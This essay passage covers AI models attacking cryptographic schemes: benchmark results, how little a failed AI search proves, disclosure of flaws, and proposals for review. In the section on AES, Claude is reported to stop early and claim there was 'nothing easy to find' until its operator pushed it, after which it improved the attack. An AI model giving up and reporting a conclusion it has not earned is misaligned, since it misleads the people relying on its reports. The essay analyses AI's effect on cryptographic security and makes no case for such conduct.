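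SpoC and KINDI both lost in NIST competitions, so specialists had little reason to keep studying them. The benchmark therefore mainly shows how much an inexpensive AI search can find in designs that people have stopped studying. HAWK was still a candidate, so its case is stronger evidence about expert review.

It also includes a test in which people did better than the models. An earlier version of AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, was among NIST's 40 first-round candidates. In May 2026 Alex Biryukov and two colleagues published an attack on the function at AIMer's core. The attack applies when somebody misuses the function by combining one secret with many public values, and it is harder with fewer values. Biryukov and his colleagues needed only 11. Two of the six models tested succeeded with 25, using a trick that is not in their paper, but none succeeded with 15 and none found the paper's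 main method. The paper came out after the models' reported training cutoffs, so it probably was not in their training data. For most of the older attacks, nobody can tell how much a model worked out and how much came from its training data.

With 16 hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known fast attacks, up from 42. It broke SIKE after 8.9 hours. In most of the new successes, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run and needed the extra time to turn it into a working attack. At full strength it broke nine more schemes, but again mostly through faulty reference code.

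All of these runs involved far less effort than the HAWK attack, in which several agents spent 60 hours on one scheme. The models are also improving quickly. Of the 49, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine; both models were released in autumn 2025. Fluri and colleagues call their results "an early and conservative indicator", and five months later they are probably best read as a minimum.

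### Does it count if an AI search finds nothing?

If surviving human attacks is evidence of security, surviving AI attacks should be too. Aumasson (2026) makes this point about AES in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*. Mythos found a slightly faster attack on a weakened version of AES, but Aumasson suggests that its failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. In November, CIRG similarly counted Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices, along with some new theoretical results, as "meaningful evidence" that schemes built on such lattices are secure.

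The AES work also shows how such evidence can mislead. In Anthropic's first runs, Claude concluded that the known attacks could not be improved and hardly tried. One run ended with a message that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". Its operator told it that models give up too early and need a lot of prompting, and later insisted on results worth publishing. Within about a week, Claude had found the improved attack on seven rounds. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs and announced that a frontier model had failed to improve on the known attacks, the announcement would have been accurate but almost worthless as evidence.

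A failed search therefore means little unless one knows how thorough the search was. One way to check is to run the same model, with the same instructions and budget, on schemes with known flaws. Fluri and colleagues' benchmark could serve this purpose. Mythos 5's 86% roughly measures the share of flaws that a two-hour search finds, but it is probably too high, because the model may remember some of the attacks and the test includes only flaws that lead to a fast attack. The AIMer result suggests that the model finds fewer flaws when it has never seen the attacks.

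Another problem is that people usually announce the attacks they find but not their failed attempts. Anthropic's July post is a partial example. It reports that Mythos recovered keys for 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, an international standard cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer, and for 6 of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent. It also reports small improvements against the Salsa20 cipher and two hash functions, and says that audits of other schemes have begun. It does not list any schemes that Mythos worked on without success, or how much effort it spent on each.

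In the invented example, 120 of the 920 schemes that survived the weaker reviewers were flawed. Suppose AI companies search only one scheme in five and announce only successes. They search 24 of the 120 flawed schemes and find flaws in 12, which leaves 108 flawed schemes among 908. The chance of a flaw in a scheme with no announcement falls from 13.0% to 11.9%. It falls much further, to 7%, if the scheme is known to have been searched without success.

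Since December, the lack of a published attack on a scheme has been even harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods. When no attack has been published, nobody may have looked for one, somebody may have looked and failed, or somebody may have found one and kept it private.

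As a remedy, CIRG proposes that AI companies report what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they put into each. This would take little work and is probably the most useful change anyone has proposed, because others could then use failed searches as evidence. A company could still exaggerate its effort, so a report would be more credible if it included the prompts and the model's results on known flaws.

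### Did the process work?

Anthropic described the HAWK attack as "cryptography research working as intended". NIST's competition exists to find weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme, and HAWK's was found with about two years of the third round left. Goldwasser (2026) likewise argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

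HAWK's outcome supports this, since users lost nothing, but how much credit the process deserves is less clear. NIST's open competition made HAWK a visible target and gave its designers a reason to publish weak keys for researchers to practice on. But two rounds of review missed the attack, and a company found it by choosing to spend about $100,000. Weaker attacks appeared the same month, so other researchers would probably have found HAWK's weakness before it became a standard, though perhaps with less time to spare.

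The argument does not apply to cryptography that people already use. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They name no algorithm, but they support a faster move to those standards as the remedy, which suggests that the affected schemes are among the older ones the standards replace. If so, researchers missed the weaknesses for far longer than HAWK existed.

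Ducas's account to Leiden University, that HAWK fell after a series of near misses, is harder to dispute. Rainbow had a similar history, since Beullens had already lowered its estimated security the year before breaking it. But if this is the normal pattern, near misses should reduce confidence when they happen. HAWK's security estimate stayed at its full claimed level until July 2026, because an attack that almost works doesn't lower it. Reviewers could record how each attack failed, and whether a theorem blocked it or it needed a step that nobody had managed yet. The attack on HAWK that van Gent and Pulles outlined in 2025 was missing such a step.

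### Too few analysts, or too strong a machine?

Matthew Green argued in July that public-key cryptography depends on a handful of convenient mathematical problems, and that too few people have ever worked on them for us to be certain no better attacks exist. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky and warns that AI mathematics might break them. Green was more hopeful at the time, arguing that because the world is replacing its public-key schemes anyway, this is a good moment for a lot of new analysis.

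HAWK fits the first part of Green's argument well. The attack needed no new mathematics, and people willing to try other symmetries might well have found it with more hours of work. The hopeful part of his argument depends on whether the attacks arrive before the new schemes are widely deployed, and whether enough schemes survive them. Green has since become less hopeful. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, described Green's October posts as "rather pessimistic" about how far AI could outperform people at attacking both symmetric ciphers and public-key schemes.

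Schneier is more optimistic because cryptographers tend to over-engineer. A month and a half later, in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), he added that a result can astonish the field without breaking any real traffic, because designers expect breakthroughs and leave a safety margin. For example, Mythos improved an attack on seven rounds of AES, but the full cipher has ten.

But not every scheme has such a margin. HAWK-512 had a margin of seven bits, and the attack reduced its security by at least 42. NIST's competition also rewards small keys and signatures, which pushes designers towards thin margins. Schneier's argument is therefore a good reason to trust AES but a weaker one to trust a scheme whose main attraction is efficiency. Designers can choose a larger margin, which makes a scheme slower and uses more bandwidth but protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

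The strongest response came from Cong Ling, whose group had tried to break HAWK. In a post to NIST's mailing list, which Saarinen reproduces, Ling concluded that people make mistakes and are slower than AI. Ling added that one can imagine a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem designed by humans, but did not predict it.

The benchmark does not support the worst case. The models failed to break most full-strength schemes, and none matched the best human attack on AIMer. But the benchmark gives models only hours and counts only attacks that can be run, and later results lend more support to Ling's view. In November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that weakens the theory behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA without threatening real keys, and the December statement concerns cryptography already in use.

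McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978 that uses error-correcting codes, is a useful comparison because people have studied it for almost half a century. The parameters of Classic McEliece, the version meant for real use, have so far held, but weaker versions are being broken quickly. Saarinen's August talk lists five new lines of attack from 2026. One of them, extended through AI experiments, recovered keys for puzzles that a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had set in 2023. The hardest puzzle solved by the May 2024 deadline had a difficulty label of 83 bits. Saarinen solved one labelled 252 bits in just over six minutes on a laptop. However, the labels assume a crude search, and the attack works only for unusual parameters. Saarinen notes that most of the new attacks would take more than 2^256 steps against Classic McEliece's parameters. Another might lead to a much faster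 attack, but its status is still unclear.

### Who gets to look

Saarinen drew a more cheerful conclusion at the workshop: "AI can't find bugs that aren't there – security improves." The first half is true of real attacks, but models and people both also produce false ones, which experts need time to refute. An error in the Guessing Game, a paper about HAWK, took several days and a few hundred prompts to expose.

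Finding a flaw improves security only if the finder tells the people who can fix it and users can switch to something better. If an attacker finds it first, security gets worse. HAWK met both conditions easily because nobody was using it.

Who can use the models also matters. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they had access to Mythos 5 only through their colleagues at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they are strengthening such safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards make attacks harder for criminals, but they also make it harder for academics to test a standard. GLM-5.2, the only model in the benchmark that anyone can download, was the weakest of the five.

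Saarinen compares the restrictions to US efforts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography, and argues that researchers need powerful open models. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) warns that two AI companies and the officials they consult may become the only people who know which parts of online encryption are weak. Open models would also help attackers, so access for vetted researchers may be a better compromise. Without either, public reviewers will increasingly have to use second-best tools, and surviving their review will be weaker evidence that a scheme is secure.

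### Proposals for changing review

No standards body appears to have adopted new rules for AI-assisted review between August and early December 2026. The existing guidance is mostly advice from researchers and companies.

The simplest proposal is to have AI models examine a scheme before its designers submit it. Anthropic expects this to become a powerful tool for developing standards, and Fluri and colleagues offer their benchmark software for the purpose. At the price of the HAWK attack, searching all 40 first-round signature schemes would have cost about $4 million, and searching the eight that remain would cost about $800,000. These sums are large for a university team but small for a government choosing a standard. Checking the results may be the bigger expense. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the AES attack and writing it up.

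A standards body would also have to repeat such a search with each new generation of models, even after publishing the standard, because next year's model may break a scheme that this year's cannot.

Expert review can also leave proofs unchecked. Saarinen points out that the full version of a conference paper can run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers did not have to read, and predicts that conferences will start to require proofs that a computer can check. Aumasson expects language models to find errors in security proofs and in estimates of what attacks cost. Either method should catch a mistake like KINDI's false proof.

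A computer-checked proof would not have protected HAWK from the July attack. HAWK's security proof assumed that certain lattice problems were hard, and the attack showed that recovering a key was easier than the designers had estimated. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from an assumption, but that doesn't show the assumption is true. Someone also has to check that the theorem is the right one. In 2025, for example, the designers had to amend the definition behind HAWK's proof.

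AI also affects the case for the hybrids that CIRG recommends. With invented numbers again, if two schemes each have a 7% chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is about 0.5%. Independence is less safe to assume now that one capable model can attack both. Two schemes with unrelated mathematics still protect better than one, but perhaps not 14 times better. The weaknesses announced in December may also affect the older half of some existing hybrids, but outsiders can't tell while the algorithms remain unnamed.

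CIRG also wants systems designed so that operators can replace a scheme quickly, which is the one measure that helps whatever flaw is found. Anthropic and OpenAI say they now plan to switch to post-quantum schemes in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which suggests that a determined organization can speed up a great deal. Other organizations depend on slower institutions, and a replacement scheme might have to go through the same government validation that took OpenSSL 19 months.

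The least settled question is what to do after breaking a system that people depend on. In July, Anthropic wrote that answering it would need input from academia, government and industry, and hoped that its results would start the discussion. Such a case arose within months. The two companies reported their findings to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and agreed with officials on what to disclose and when. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix. But a flaw in a mathematical problem has no single vendor, and fixing it means replacing the scheme everywhere.

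The Rupture Brief recounts that on 2 December, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement three days after the warnings, and did not name in it any outside cryptographer who had checked the findings.

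CIRG, which Schneier says will review cryptographic results found by AI, could do that checking in confidence. It could then tell the public how serious a flaw is without revealing how to exploit it. But the companies and the government would first have to show CIRG results they have chosen to keep secret, and it has no power to make them.
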